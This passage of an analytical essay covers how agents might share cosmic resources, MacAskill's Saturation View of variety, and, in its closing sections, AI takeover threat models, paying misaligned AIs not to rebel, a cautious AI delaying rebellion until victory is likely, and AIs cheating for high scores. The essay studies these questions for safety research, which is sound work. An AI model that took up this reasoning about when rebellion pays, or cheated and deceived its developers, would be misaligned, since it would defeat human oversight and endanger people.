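A more speculative proposal would need neither contracts nor taxes. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making (2017)* starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. If the players are computer programs with identical code, each can be sure that the other will make the same choice. They should then cooperate according to evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what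 it indicates about the rest of the world, but cheat according to standard causal decision theory, which counts only what an act causes.

If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many beings who make decisions much as we do, in places we can never reach. On the evidential view, a person who spends a dollar on the shared good gains evidence that these distant beings do too. This removes the temptation to free-ride, because if she keeps her dollar, she should expect the others to keep theirs. It also gives a sole ruler of Earth a reason to fund the shared good, since his partners in the bargain live elsewhere.

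The strength of this reason depends on how much the shared good gains relative to what the private projects she values lose. Suppose a trillion distant beings decide as she does and value the same shared good, but only ten of them have private projects that she values. If she moves a dollar to the shared good, she expects it to gain a trillion dollars and those projects to lose ten, a ratio of 100 billion to one. Even if she values the private projects a billion times as much as the shared good, the gain is worth 100 times the loss to her. If the trillion beings' decisions are only 1 percent correlated with hers, while the ten beings' decisions match hers exactly, the gain and loss are equal.

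Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor disagree about how large the ratio is. It could be close to one if nearly everyone who reasons like a given person also shares that person's private aims. It is largest for someone whose private aims concern only themselves, because no distant being shares those aims.

The causal decision theorist objects that the distant beings will act the same way whatever she does. Whether or not they fund the shared good, she values a galaxy of her own copies more than a galaxy of the shared good. An evidential decision theorist agrees that she can't influence them, but says that her choice changes how likely she should think they are to fund it. Philosophers still dispute which theory is right. The plan also gives nothing to someone who cares only about the difference she makes, because she doesn't cause the distant beings' spending.

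Even people who accept the evidential view would have to settle on a plan without talking to each other. Treutlein shows that they can capture all the gains from cooperation only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values. He suggests Nash's bargaining rule as a natural way to choose the weights, but finds that some groups could do better by breaking away. He also leaves open what to expect everyone to do without cooperation, which is the baseline for measuring any gain. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of this literature says the subject is not currently a research priority for the organisation.

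### When the deals fail

Coordination doesn't change how much people give if they spend fixed fractions of their wealth on each kind of want, as much of today's giving suggests they do. Someone who gives 6 percent to the shared good will still give 6 percent if everyone else matches her.

When private wants have diminishing returns, the distribution of power can have the opposite effect. Suppose each person's value is √*x* + √*g*, where *x* is spending on that person's private wants and *g* is total spending on the shared good. A sole ruler would spend half of everything on each. A hundred people who divided the same wealth but couldn't coordinate would spend only about 1 percent on the shared good, because satisfying a hundred people's private wants takes much more wealth than satisfying one person's. If they could coordinate, they would spend about 99 percent on it. Spreading power without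 a way to coordinate can therefore be worse for the shared good than leaving one person in charge.

With threshold wants, a ruler can give more to the shared good than even a coordinated group would. Imagine 1,000 people and 1,500 galaxies. Each person wants one galaxy for private use and has no private use for a second. Each values a galaxy given to the shared good at 1/2,000 of their first private galaxy. A ruler would keep one galaxy and give 1,499 to the shared good. The group would keep 1,000 and give only 500, because even if all 1,000 people gave up their private galaxies together, each would gain only half as much as they lost.

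People with no shared aims have nothing to fund together, and people who agree on everything don't need a deal. Between these extremes, people may prefer to fund something that only part of the population values. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values a unit of resources at 1 if it is spent on copies of himself, 0.01 if spent on his nation, and 0.0001 if spent on the good that everyone shares. If he has a billion fellow nationalists in a population of 10 billion, he will choose the national project, because each unit he gives returns 10 million through it and 1 million through the universal one.

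The chosen good may also be worthless or harmful by other people's standards. Groups might set aside huge regions as nature reserves or devote resources to excessive punishment. A total utilitarian outside the group could then wish that its members had never cooperated, since galaxies full of happy copies would at least have contained happy people. A group of only humans might support human-like lives when other kinds of mind could flourish more on the same resources. Shared aims also let an extortionist frighten the whole group with one threat.

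### How much linear people can gain

A linear person who owns a fraction *s* of everything gets *s* of the achievable value by acting alone. If everyone pools their resources to make a good worth a fraction *h* of his ideal, he gets *h*. He gains from pooling if *h* is greater than *s*, so someone who owns very little can gain from a good he hardly cares about, while someone who owns a large share needs one close to his ideal.

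A large gain from a bargain can still leave someone far short of what he wants. For the hedonist and her neighbour, a 90 percent hybrid reduces the loss from sharing from 50 percent to 10 percent. In the example with a million galaxies, the thousandfold gain reduces the loss only from 99.9999 percent to 99.9 percent, because each person would value owning every galaxy and filling them all with copies at a million units.

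The difference affects what people would risk to avoid sharing. Without a deal, someone with one of the million galaxies would stake it on any chance better than one in a million of seizing them all. With the deal, he would want a chance better than one in a thousand, and the hedonist with her hybrid would want one better than nine in ten.

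## Variety and the Saturation View

Someone who wants to fill many galaxies with copies of the happiest possible life assumes that the billionth copy is worth as much as the first. If later copies are worth less, she may need fewer galaxies and may gain more from neighbours who live differently.

### Does a second copy count?

Philosophers first asked whether an exact copy of an experience is a second experience. In *One Self*, Zuboff (1990) argued that it isn't. He imagined two identical brains on an operating table, one of them yours, receiving identical stimulation. A scientist swaps a quarter of one brain for the matching quarter of the other, then another quarter, until everything has changed places. No single swap seems to move you across the table, yet the result is the same as if the scientist had exchanged the whole brains at once. Zuboff concluded that there was only one experience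 all along, present in both brains, just as there is only one *Huckleberry Finn* however many copies a bookshop holds.

Bostrom's *Quantity of experience* (2006) defended the opposite view. If Zuboff were right, copying a brain in agony would cause no extra pain. In an infinite universe, where every possible brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere, nobody could cause any pain or pleasure. People would also struggle to learn from observation, because mistaken instrument readings would be as common as correct ones. Bostrom replied to the operating table case that there is one experience on each side throughout, however we describe the move.

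Even if there are two experiences, they might be worth less than twice as much as one. In Dai's *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, our world is one of 100 identical simulations, and the organisation that runs them is short of money. It can keep one for certain, or gamble on a 1 percent chance of keeping all 100 and a 99 percent chance of losing them all. On average, one simulation survives either way, but Dai preferred to keep one for certain. Like Bostrom's lotteries over galaxies, this choice shows that value grows less than proportionally with quantity, but not how soon it levels off. One reader replied that if somebody else were certain to keep another 50 copies running, it would seem more reasonable to be indifferent between the two options.

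Zuboff's view would not make a total utilitarian easier to satisfy. As MacAskill points out, changing the shade of one object in the background would restore a copy's full value. The ideal future would then contain a vast number of lives with only trivial differences, and it would take as many galaxies as before.

### Why most theories prefer copies

In April 2026, Forethought published a draft by MacAskill, based on work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, that describes a view on which additional near-copies of a life add less and less value. It begins by comparing two worlds of the same size. In Variety, everyone has a very good life and hardly any two lives are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but two widely accepted principles imply that Homogeneity is.

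Pareto holds that if the same people exist in two worlds, and some are better off in the first while nobody is worse off, the first is better. Anonymity holds that two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare. Suppose Variety contains three people, with welfare levels of 8, 9 and 10. If the first two rise to 10 while their lives stay as different as before, the world is better by Pareto. All three people are now at 10, just as in Homogeneity, so by Anonymity the improved world is exactly as good as Homogeneity, and Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

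The total, average and critical-level views all rank Homogeneity higher, and so do egalitarian views, since everyone there is equally well off. The variable value theories of the 1980s don't give weight to variety either, because they discount extra people however different those people are. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem. It could become a practical problem if a civilisation learned to copy digital minds perfectly and fill galaxies with hedonium.

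MacAskill accepts that variety helps people learn and hedges against being wrong about what is valuable, but he thinks it also matters in itself. If one moment of love or insight were better than anything humans have yet felt, and another took the same resources and were very slightly better, a monoculture would repeat the second forever and never contain the first. He also expects that most people, offered an enormously long life, would choose many wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, even if they could never get bored. If an impartial person should judge a world as though she had to live every life in it, the same preference would apply across lives. Finally, the first person to reach the South Pole seems to have achieved more than the thousandth.

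Several critics think these intuitions have another source. Paolo Lammens, commenting on the essay, argued that nobody can really imagine being immune to boredom, and that the welfare figures already include whatever people lose through monotony. A reader on the forum LessWrong said that without memory of past experiences, they would pick the better experience again. A reader of Forethought's newsletter pointed out that the best-off person's friends would not exist in a world of copies, so everyone's memories of friendship would be false.

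Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* agrees that the varied future is better, but treats variety as necessary for discovering what is valuable. It appeals to John Stuart Mill, who thought that "experiments in living" show people which lives are worth living. On this account, no theorist can list the valuable kinds of life in advance.

### A map of possible experiences

The Saturation View needs something like that list. It starts with a space of types of experience, in which similar types lie close together. Types differ in qualities such as joy or awe, sights or sounds, and simplicity or complexity. The type of an experience does not include how good the experience is.

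Each good experience adds "intensity" to its own type in proportion to its welfare, and a smaller amount to nearby types. Beyond a limited distance it adds nothing. A concave function with a ceiling, φ, then converts the total intensity at each type into value, so the first experiences of a kind add more than later ones. Bad experiences go through the same steps separately. With a finite number of types, the value of a world is

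*V* = Σ *c*ᵢ φ(*I*ᵢ⁺) − Σ *c*ᵢ φ(*I*ᵢ⁻),

where *I*ᵢ⁺ and *I*ᵢ⁻ are the good and bad intensity at type *i*, and *c*ᵢ is the most value that type can contribute. In the full theory, an integral over a continuous space replaces the sums.

This example has three types of experience, A, B and C, each of which can contribute at most 1. Every experience has a welfare of 1, and φ(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 10), so ten experiences of one type bring that type's contribution to half its maximum. In the last column, the types lie in a row, and each experience also adds half its intensity to the types next to its own.

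| Population | Value if types are entirely separate | Value if neighbouring types overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of A | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| 1 of each | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 30 of A | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| 10 of each | 1.5 | 1.87 |

When the types are separate, ten experiences of each type are worth twice as much as 30 copies of one. Overlap shrinks that advantage, because some of the intensity from the copies of A reaches B. With only three experiences, the mixed population has a much smaller advantage, since no type is crowded yet. In a crowded world, higher welfare can't make up for a lack of variety. Even if the 30 copies of A each had a welfare of a million, together they would be worth less than 1 when the types are separate.

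MacAskill doesn't expect crowding to matter at ordinary scales. He thinks the full space would need to contain at least trillions of trillions of types, and in one example a type reaches half its maximum value only after trillions of trillions of trillions of copies. The saturation view would then agree closely with the total view in any world like ours. He compares the total view to Newtonian physics, which works well until conditions become extreme.

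### What changes for the older problems

The theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by limiting how much of the space barely good experiences can fill. MacAskill illustrates this with a grid of nine types of experience, eight with high welfare and one with low. If 10⁴⁹ beings enjoy each of the eight high types at a welfare of 10, the world is worth almost 9, the maximum. A world of 10¹⁰⁰ beings at a welfare of 0.001 can fill only the ninth type and is worth less than 1.

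Ng's argument for the Repugnant Conclusion includes a step that makes everyone equally well off and slightly raises average wellbeing. MacAskill accepts that step only if the types of experience stay the same. A world of wonderful experiences can't become a world of barely good ones without losing some types, because creative insight or a sense of the sublime can't be only barely good for the person who has it.

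Lammens calls this limit an ad hoc patch, since barely good lives might come in more forms than excellent ones. MacAskill concedes that he partly chose the structure to produce a plausible theory. One reader asked why value should have a ceiling instead of growing logarithmically. Logarithmic growth would bring back the Repugnant Conclusion.

The limit doesn't apply to what Parfit called rollercoaster lives, in which great joy and great misery almost cancel out, because these lives can include every type of joy. MacAskill prefers to count experiences instead of whole lives, and accepts that enough rollercoaster lives could be better than a utopia. He finds this much less repugnant. Counting whole lives would have its own drawback, since the theory would favour helping people with unusual lives over worse-off people whose lives resemble many others.

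Because the space can hold only a finite amount of value, the view rejects extreme gambles. It also suggests stopping the devil's series of trades when multiplying happiness by ten would mostly add near-copies of experiences that already exist in abundance. This works only if the maximum values of all the types add up to a finite number, which MacAskill builds into the theory.

The ceiling also gives infinite populations a finite value. The total view assigns the same infinite total to infinitely many people at welfare 2 as to infinitely many at welfare 1. One rival approach adds up welfare within ever larger regions of space, which implies that moving happy planets an inch closer together can outweigh any finite number of added dystopias. On the Saturation View, location doesn't matter, and a world with infinitely many copies of one good life improves if it gains even a few very different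 good lives.

The Saturation View runs into difficulty if infinitely many beings have already had every type of experience, because an extra good life then adds nothing. MacAskill says we may well live in such a world. He leans towards using numbers that include infinitesimals, so that the extra life would still make the world better by an infinitely small amount. Bostrom's complaint about Zuboff's view then applies in a milder form, since an act of torture would make such a world only infinitesimally worse.

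How much value a new life adds can depend on other people's lives, so the theory violates separability. MacAskill argues that any theory that values variety must violate it, because variety is a relation between lives. If two populations have experiences so different that they affect no types in common, their values add up. The ancient Egyptians therefore matter to a decision about having children only if their experiences were similar to those the children would have. If trillions of perfect copies of an Egyptian society had already existed, he thinks it would be natural to prefer creating something new.

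Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, raise a broader form of the Egyptian objection against another theory, which adds up the average welfare of each generation. MacAskill could answer that the existence of similar lives is relevant to how much value a new one adds. But as Tobias Häberli wrote in a comment on the essay, a deep and happy life would then add almost nothing if enough distant aliens had lived similar ones, and nobody could find out whether they had. He also objected that the rarity of such cases is a weak defence, because the Repugnant Conclusion, which the Saturation View aims to avoid, involves equally enormous numbers.

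### Suffering that stops counting

MacAskill regards very bad worlds as the strongest objection to his view. If suffering saturates as happiness does, the view has the same problem as other values with a floor. In the three-type example, the first ten torments at a welfare of −1 subtract 0.5 from the value of the world. Once there have been 1,000 similar torments, ten more subtract only about 0.0001. A single new pleasure with a welfare of 0.01 adds ten times that, so on this view we should accept the ten extra torments if the pleasure required them.

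Häberli replied that torture is just as bad for the victim even if others have suffered in the same way. A reader on LessWrong noted that the suffering of factory-farmed animals might count for less than people usually assume, since much of it is presumably alike.

MacAskill also considers letting suffering add up without limit, but tiny risks of terrible outcomes could then dominate every decision, as on other unbounded views. Adding enough barely bad lives to a world of bliss could also make it worse than a world of torment. He therefore leans towards a floor on how bad suffering can make a world, but points out that any theory with a floor gives implausible verdicts on some gambles. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or already full of suffering, and you can take a gamble that creates one barely good life if it is empty and a trillion miserable ones if it is full. If the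 existing suffering is close enough to the floor, the gamble has positive expected value.

MacAskill suggests setting the floor extremely low, so that such cases arise only with astronomical numbers of near-copies. If the floor is further from zero than the ceiling is, no amount of happiness could make up for some large and varied populations of sufferers. People also disagree about whether a hell with many kinds of torture is worse than one that repeats the same torture. He weakly feels that the varied hell is worse, but notes that the theory could treat all suffering as a single type.

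A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised a related objection, that on this view it could be better to let one person taste the first ever M&M than to give infinitely many people lives of perfect bliss, if many others had already lived such lives. With the same formula, once 100,000 lives of one blissful type exist, no number of further lives of that type can add more than 0.0001 in value. Tasting a sweet would add 0.001 if the experience had a welfare of 0.01 and was the only one of its type.

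The reader assumed that the infinitely many people would otherwise have lives not worth living. Relieving them could still add a great deal of value, unless enough similar misery remained elsewhere. MacAskill does not discuss this case in his published replies. His assumptions make it less likely to arise, since it takes an enormous number of near-copies to crowd a type, and minor pleasures can fill only a small region. But the total value that further blissful lives of a crowded type can add may become arbitrarily small, so some new minor pleasure could always outweigh any number of them.

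### Better for whom?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that turning Homogeneity into Variety makes some people worse off and benefits nobody. MacAskill replied that anyone who values art, knowledge or nature apart from its effect on welfare also has to reject the Pareto principle. He added that a person who chooses a varied life gives up the best possible experience at some moments to make the life as a whole better. If the boundaries between people don't matter morally, a world can be better in the same way. Thornley's objection is stronger against someone who thinks those boundaries matter, since a stranger's different pleasures can't compensate a person the way later moments in their own life can.

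*The Reified Referent*, another critique from 2026, uses a case in which nobody is worse off. Two beings live in sealed rooms and will never learn of each other. In one world, the first being has a foot massage and the second eats a wonderful meal. In the other, both eat the meal, and each enjoys the hour as much as before. Neither is better off in the first world, yet the Saturation View ranks it higher. The essay argues that only an imaginary spectator who compares the rooms has this preference.

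The essay admits that the total view also needs someone to add up welfare that no single being feels, but replies that adding only counts what each being experiences, whereas valuing variety also counts what a spectator prefers. One commenter answered that adding is itself a choice of method. Another defended discounting similar experiences, arguing that if two experiences are identical, neither being could tell which was theirs, so in a sense nobody benefits from the second. The commenter added that it would be strange if changing one pixel in someone's field of vision suddenly gave the second experience its full value, so its value should increase gradually as the two become less alike.

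### What the view implies for sharing

The draft does not discuss how people should divide the cosmos, but its formula has consequences for anyone who accepts it. Suppose a saturationist divides her resources evenly among types that cost the same and don't overlap. Let λ be the intensity that the whole affectable universe could give each type, measured in multiples of the amount that brings a type halfway to its maximum. With a curve of the same form as before, a share *s* is worth

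*v*(*s*) = *s*(1 + λ) / (1 + λ*s*).

| λ | Value of a 1% share |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 100 | 50.5% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

If the universe is too small to crowd the space of types, someone who holds the Saturation View is as resource-hungry as a total utilitarian. As one type fills up, she can move on to others, so the total value she sees levels off only when most of the space is crowded. In practice, she would start with the types that need the fewest resources, so her returns would start to diminish earlier.

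Under MacAskill's illustrative figures, which row is right, and therefore how much value is lost by sharing, could depend on what counts as one experience. With 10²⁴ types, and 10³⁶ copies needed to bring each halfway to its maximum, the whole space needs 10⁶⁰ copies to get halfway. If each of the 10⁵⁸ human lives in Bostrom's estimate counts as one copy, λ is 0.01, and a 1 percent share is worth about 1 percent as much as the whole. If every second of a century-long life counts as a separate experience, λ is about 30 million, and a 1 percent share is worth practically as much as the whole.

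The shape of her value curve also depends on who else exists. It becomes nearly linear if enough similar experiences already exist elsewhere, by the earlier argument about universe-wide ceilings. Civilisations whose experiences are nothing like ours would leave it unchanged.

Neighbours matter for the same reason. Suppose someone controls enough resources for 60 experiences but can produce only type A. In the example with three separate types, she achieves 0.86. If she gives half her resources to a neighbour who produces 30 of type B, the total rises to 1.5, a 75 percent improvement by her own standards. She would gain nothing from the gift if she could produce B equally well herself. But MacAskill suggests that even a wide range of joyful, human-inspired lives might fill only a small part of the space, with much of the rest open only to AI or alien forms of life. A saturationist therefore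 has this reason to welcome strangers, but someone who wants only copies of one life does not.

MacAskill also describes variety as a possible moral public good. If three people can each create ten experiences, and each chooses the best type, A, they produce a total value of 0.75. If they instead agree to specialise in different types, they produce 1.5. But each may still be tempted to choose A and leave variety to the others.

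A saturationist and a total utilitarian have very unequal stakes in who controls the galaxies. If her varied lives produced 95 percent as much happiness per unit of resources as copies of the best one, he would lose only 5 percent by letting her run everything. If he ran everything and made only copies, then with 10²⁴ separate types and λ at 0.01, she would get about 10⁻²² of what she could have achieved herself. He might therefore readily accept her terms. However, MacAskill has also guessed that the best lives may be far better than lives only slightly different from them. If so, the total utilitarian would lose much more than 5 percent by giving her control, and he would have nearly as much reason as she does to want it himself.

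## AI systems with linear or diminishing returns

Some of the parties that divide the cosmos may be AI systems with aims nobody intended. If such a system could overpower everyone else, humanity's share would depend on how much the system would lose by leaving one. If it might lose a fight, people could try offering it something in exchange for cooperation, and how much they would have to offer would depend on its returns to resources.

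### Seventy-seven dollars from a billionaire

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a superintelligence would not leave Earth alone just because the solar system is large. He was responding to some optimists who claim it would, in MIRI's 2024 *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so a machine that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to about $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, which Arnault won't give a stranger just because he is rich.

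An AI with linear returns would lose almost nothing by leaving the gap, but if it values nothing that lives on Earth, it has no reason to accept even that small loss.

Trade may not give an AI a reason to share resources with humans. By the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one makes everything more efficiently. Yudkowsky argued, however, that the law doesn't guarantee the weaker party enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than their hay. To keep their sunlight through trade, humans would have to use it to produce more of what the AI values than the AI could produce with it.

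He also gave two reasons for expecting at least one AI to want all the sunlight. A company whose AI escaped to the woods and lived contentedly on one small solar panel would call it a failure and build another. And if training produces an AI with a hundred aims, only one has to be insatiable, because the AI would spend whatever resources were left over on that one, as people with several wants do.

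Yudkowsky meant this argument to show only that the size of the solar system doesn't protect anyone. He argues elsewhere that an AI would be indifferent to people. He noted that if an AI did care, space would hardly matter. All human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

### How much concern would be enough

Nate Soares of the same institute made a similar case in *But why would the AI kill us?*, and Christiano objected in the comments. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. With so little to gain, he argued, a very slight preference for or against human survival would determine whether the AI did it. Humanity would willingly spend more than a trillionth of its resources (about $100 a year) on treating fictional characters well or respecting gods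 that people are fairly sure don't exist.

Suppose an AI has linear aims but also values humanity's survival at a fraction ε of what the whole affectable universe is worth to it. If sparing humanity requires a fraction *s* of its resources, the AI should spare humanity whenever ε is greater than *s*.

The sunlight hardly matters on this scale, since the Sun is one star in 10²². The main loss comes from delay. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), estimated that keeping people alive would probably slow an AI's expansion by less than a month, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of its eventual resources. That fits Ord's figure for cosmic expansion, which implies that a month's delay loses about one part in 60 billion. The loss might be a trillionth if people were kept only as digital copies.

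Greenblatt guessed an 85 percent chance that AIs which had seized power would have at least this slight motivation. They might care a little themselves, or expect a reward from other civilisations that care. But he saw about a 20 percent chance that slight concern would not be enough. An impatient AI might mind a month's delay a great deal. If several AIs were racing for the same resources, each could lose much of its share by slowing down. Or an AI might never get round to such a minor priority, as often happens in human organisations.

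Slight concern for people also wouldn't protect them if killing them helped an AI win power. Mainly for these reasons, Greenblatt still expected a takeover to kill about half of all living people, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. Christiano also thought that war between AIs, or between AIs and humans, was more likely to cause extinction than indifference was. One of Greenblatt's readers put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15 percent.

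Soares's main reply was that making an AI care a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as making it share human values in general. An AI that cared about something resembling humans might prefer to replace them with something that fit its preference better. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* raised further problems. One asked why an AI that devoted a trillionth of its concern to human wishes wouldn't devote another trillionth to enjoying power over others. Another suggested that an AI willing to pay a dollar for someone's survival would let them die once air and food cost more.

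A third reader thought the Arnault analogy was unfair because humanity would be asking to keep something it already has. A closer comparison would be a founder whose company earned $77 a year until Arnault took it over, and who now asks him for $77 a year as a pension. Many people would expect Arnault to agree. But this appeals to a sense of fairness that an AI may not have. Both sides largely accept that sharing with humanity would take a tiny fraction of an AI's resources. They disagree about what an AI would care about, and their only evidence is analogies and one example of an intelligent species.

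They also disagree about how much a small share would be worth to humans. Soares said that whether people end up on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo matters little compared with losing the rest of the universe. Carl Shulman answered that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed. Soares's view fits linear values, while the concern Shulman described fits satiable ones. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that humanity will probably survive with a small fraction of the resources within reach, and points out that having less matter would limit how far people could develop and how long they could last.

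### Paying an AI not to rebel

People may have something to offer AIs until one is sure that it could rebel successfully. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to have steeply diminishing returns to resources. If an AI trained this way still had the wrong aims, such as making paperclips, a small payment could be enough to keep it from rebelling.

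Suppose an AI thinks it has a 50 percent chance of seizing the universe, and that failure would leave it with nothing. If its value is linear in resources, rebelling is worth half the universe to it, so people would have to offer it more than half, even if it were certain that they would deliver. If it thinks there is only a 51 percent chance that they will deliver, they would have to offer more than 98 percent.

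Thornley and MacAskill would instead aim for constant absolute risk aversion, which means that the AI's choices between gambles don't depend on how rich it already is. If *w* is its wealth in dollars, its value is

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−α*w*),

where a larger α means more caution. This is the exponential curve again, measured in dollars instead of shares. In their main example, α is 0.01. Seizing the universe is then worth almost exactly 1, so a 50 percent chance of it is worth 0.5. A 51 percent chance of receiving *x* dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)). Cooperation is better if

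0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)) > 0.5,

which means that e^(−0.01*x*) must be less than 1/51. So *x* must be greater than 100 × ln 51, or about $393.18, which Thornley and MacAskill round up to $394. If the AI discounts future income by 10 percent a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day is worth that much to it.

More generally, if the AI thinks it would be paid with probability *p* and would win a rebellion with probability *q*, the payment has to exceed

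(1/α) × ln(*p* / (*p* − *q*)).

The table applies this to an AI with a 50 percent chance of winning.

| Chance of being paid | Linear AI needs more than | α = 0.01 | α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% of the universe | $69 | $693,000 |
| 90% | 56% | $81 | $811,000 |
| 60% | 83% | $179 | $1.79 million |
| 51% | 98% | $393 | $3.93 million |
| 50% or less | No offer works | No offer works | No offer works |

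The last column describes an AI that is 10,000 times less risk-averse, so its price is 10,000 times higher. Thornley and MacAskill multiply the rounded figure of $394 to get $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which they think a superintelligent worker would easily earn.

As the bottom row shows, the plan works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid for cooperating than to succeed in rebelling. Otherwise, even an offer of the whole universe would fail, because rebelling gives the AI at least as good a chance of the same prize. But a very small difference in probability is enough for a cautious AI. With α at 0.01 and a 50.0001 percent chance of payment, the price is still only about $1,300.

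People could also pay an AI for particular services. Suppose solving a problem in safety research would cut an AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50 to 49 percent. A linear AI would want almost 2 percent of the universe to solve it, but the AI with α = 0.01 would do it for $1.99.

### Why the exact curve matters

Ordinary caution about money would not make an AI accept offers as low as those in the table. Thornley and MacAskill describe an AI that prefers a guaranteed $40 to a 50% chance of $100. An AI that valued resources by their square root would make the same choice, but it would still want more than a quarter of the universe in exchange for a 50% chance of all of it. An AI would accept the low offers in the table only if the value it placed on resources had a ceiling that a small sum nearly reached.

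An AI can also be too cautious. Suppose it can either steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success or cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394. It cooperates if α is 0.01 but steals if α is above about 0.07.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI content with "good enough" might not stay that way, since it could build an ambitious successor that would also be good enough. Thornley and MacAskill give reasons to think their AI would be more stable. It always prefers the option with the highest expected utility, so it satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and nobody can exploit it through a series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain. It also wouldn't become bolder by treating many independent gambles as a package, because if it dislikes each gamble, it also dislikes the package.

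However, the curve never stops rising, so the AI would still prefer to take everything if it could do so without risk. Diminishing returns would only reduce the value it loses by sparing people. With α at 0.01 and resources worth $10,000, less than 10⁻⁴³ of the possible value is left to gain, so to spare people this AI would need far less concern for humanity than a linear AI would, though with no concern at all it would still take the sunlight.

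The curve also has an upper limit but no lower limit, which can make the AI extremely sensitive to bad outcomes. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones equally strongly. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. An AI that cared about human welfare in the same way might refuse useful instructions, or even try to end humanity, to prevent a small chance of something worse. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against giving this curve to an AI whose only aim is to maximise welfare.

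Even an AI that fears catastrophe may prefer cooperation to rebellion. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of 2,000 red paperclips, and only a successful rebellion would prevent them. Rebelling would cut that chance to 10 percent. If the AI cooperated, it would have a 10.2 percent chance of facing the disaster with $394 to spend on blue paperclips, and a 9.8 percent chance of facing it with nothing. The AI prefers to cooperate because, on this curve, the money makes the disaster so much less bad.

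### When payment stops working

Thornley and MacAskill accept that an AI almost certain of victory would rebel. They hope people could pay earlier, less confident AIs to help make the later ones safe. The plan therefore gives people time, and its value depends on how they use it.

Caution could also remove an early warning. A linear AI with nothing to lose might rebel with a 5 percent chance of success, and it would probably fail, alerting everyone to the danger. A well-paid, cautious AI with the same aims would wait. If its chance of winning later rose above the chance it gave to being paid, the first rebellion anyone saw might succeed. Paying AIs to reveal their aims, as Thornley and MacAskill propose, is a partial remedy. If an AI could spend its money as it liked, subject to safety checks, and bought paperclips, people would learn what it wanted.

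Small payments would add little to an AI's power, but the AI has to believe they will arrive. People control most of what an AI sees, and many users make it false offers. Thornley and MacAskill recommend actually paying, so that AIs can see a long record of kept promises. They would pay each running copy separately, in case copies don't care about one another's income. They would also pay far more than the minimum, in case they misjudged an AI's caution. They add that generous pay may be the right thing to do if AIs have interests, as Shulman and Bostrom's digital minds would.

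### Giving an AI the cheap things it wants

An AI may also accidentally acquire wants that take few resources to satisfy. Alex Mallen discusses these in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026). For example, an AI might want high scores for its work. If it can get them only by cheating, it has a reason to deceive its developers. The developers could promise it a high score on every task unless they caught it behaving dangerously, plus a small bonus for good work. Mallen compares this want to hunger, which can drive decent people to steal but is easy to satisfy honestly.

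Developers would look for a payment that the AI values about as much as a 99 percent chance of the best cheap thing they could give it. If the AI had no other unintended wants, it would rebel only if its chance of success exceeded 99 percent of its confidence that developers would keep their promise. An AI that was 90 percent confident would need about an 89 percent chance of success.

Mallen warns that some wants only look easy to satisfy. High scores are enough for an AI that wants them for their own sake, but an AI that wants them because they shape its successors may be after lasting power. Satisfying an AI's easily met wants could also leave its behavior driven mostly by the harder ones. If 90 percent of an AI's motivation were for high scores and 10 percent for control of the world, generous scores would leave control as almost the only thing it still had to work for. It might also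 try less hard on ordinary tasks, though developers could test for that.

Mallen thinks the biggest current obstacle is probably finding out which cheaply satisfied preferences an AI has, because it may not be willing to reveal them. When he tried a version of his procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, it generally denied having preferences. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 more for completing the task, and in the other it refused to choose. Mallen donated the $55. The denials could be accurate, or the model could have learned that developers disapprove of such preferences.

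### How cautious AI models are now

Researchers have begun to measure how language models handle risk, often by asking them to choose between lotteries. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that training them to be helpful, harmless and honest made them more risk-averse. A 10 percent rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2 to 8 percent fall in its appetite for risk, and the caution persisted under prompts meant to counter it. Developers may already be making AIs more cautious, but these percentages don't show whether the value a model places on additional resources levels off at $400, at a galaxy's worth, or never.

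Some models don't choose consistently enough to have a single curve. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the choices of 20 models and human volunteers when they were told the odds and when they had to infer them from past results. Models trained to reason chose in much the same way in both cases, regardless of the order of the options or whether the outcomes were gains or losses. Conversational models were less rational, and all three factors affected their choices. Comparisons between open models suggested that training in mathematics explained much of the difference.

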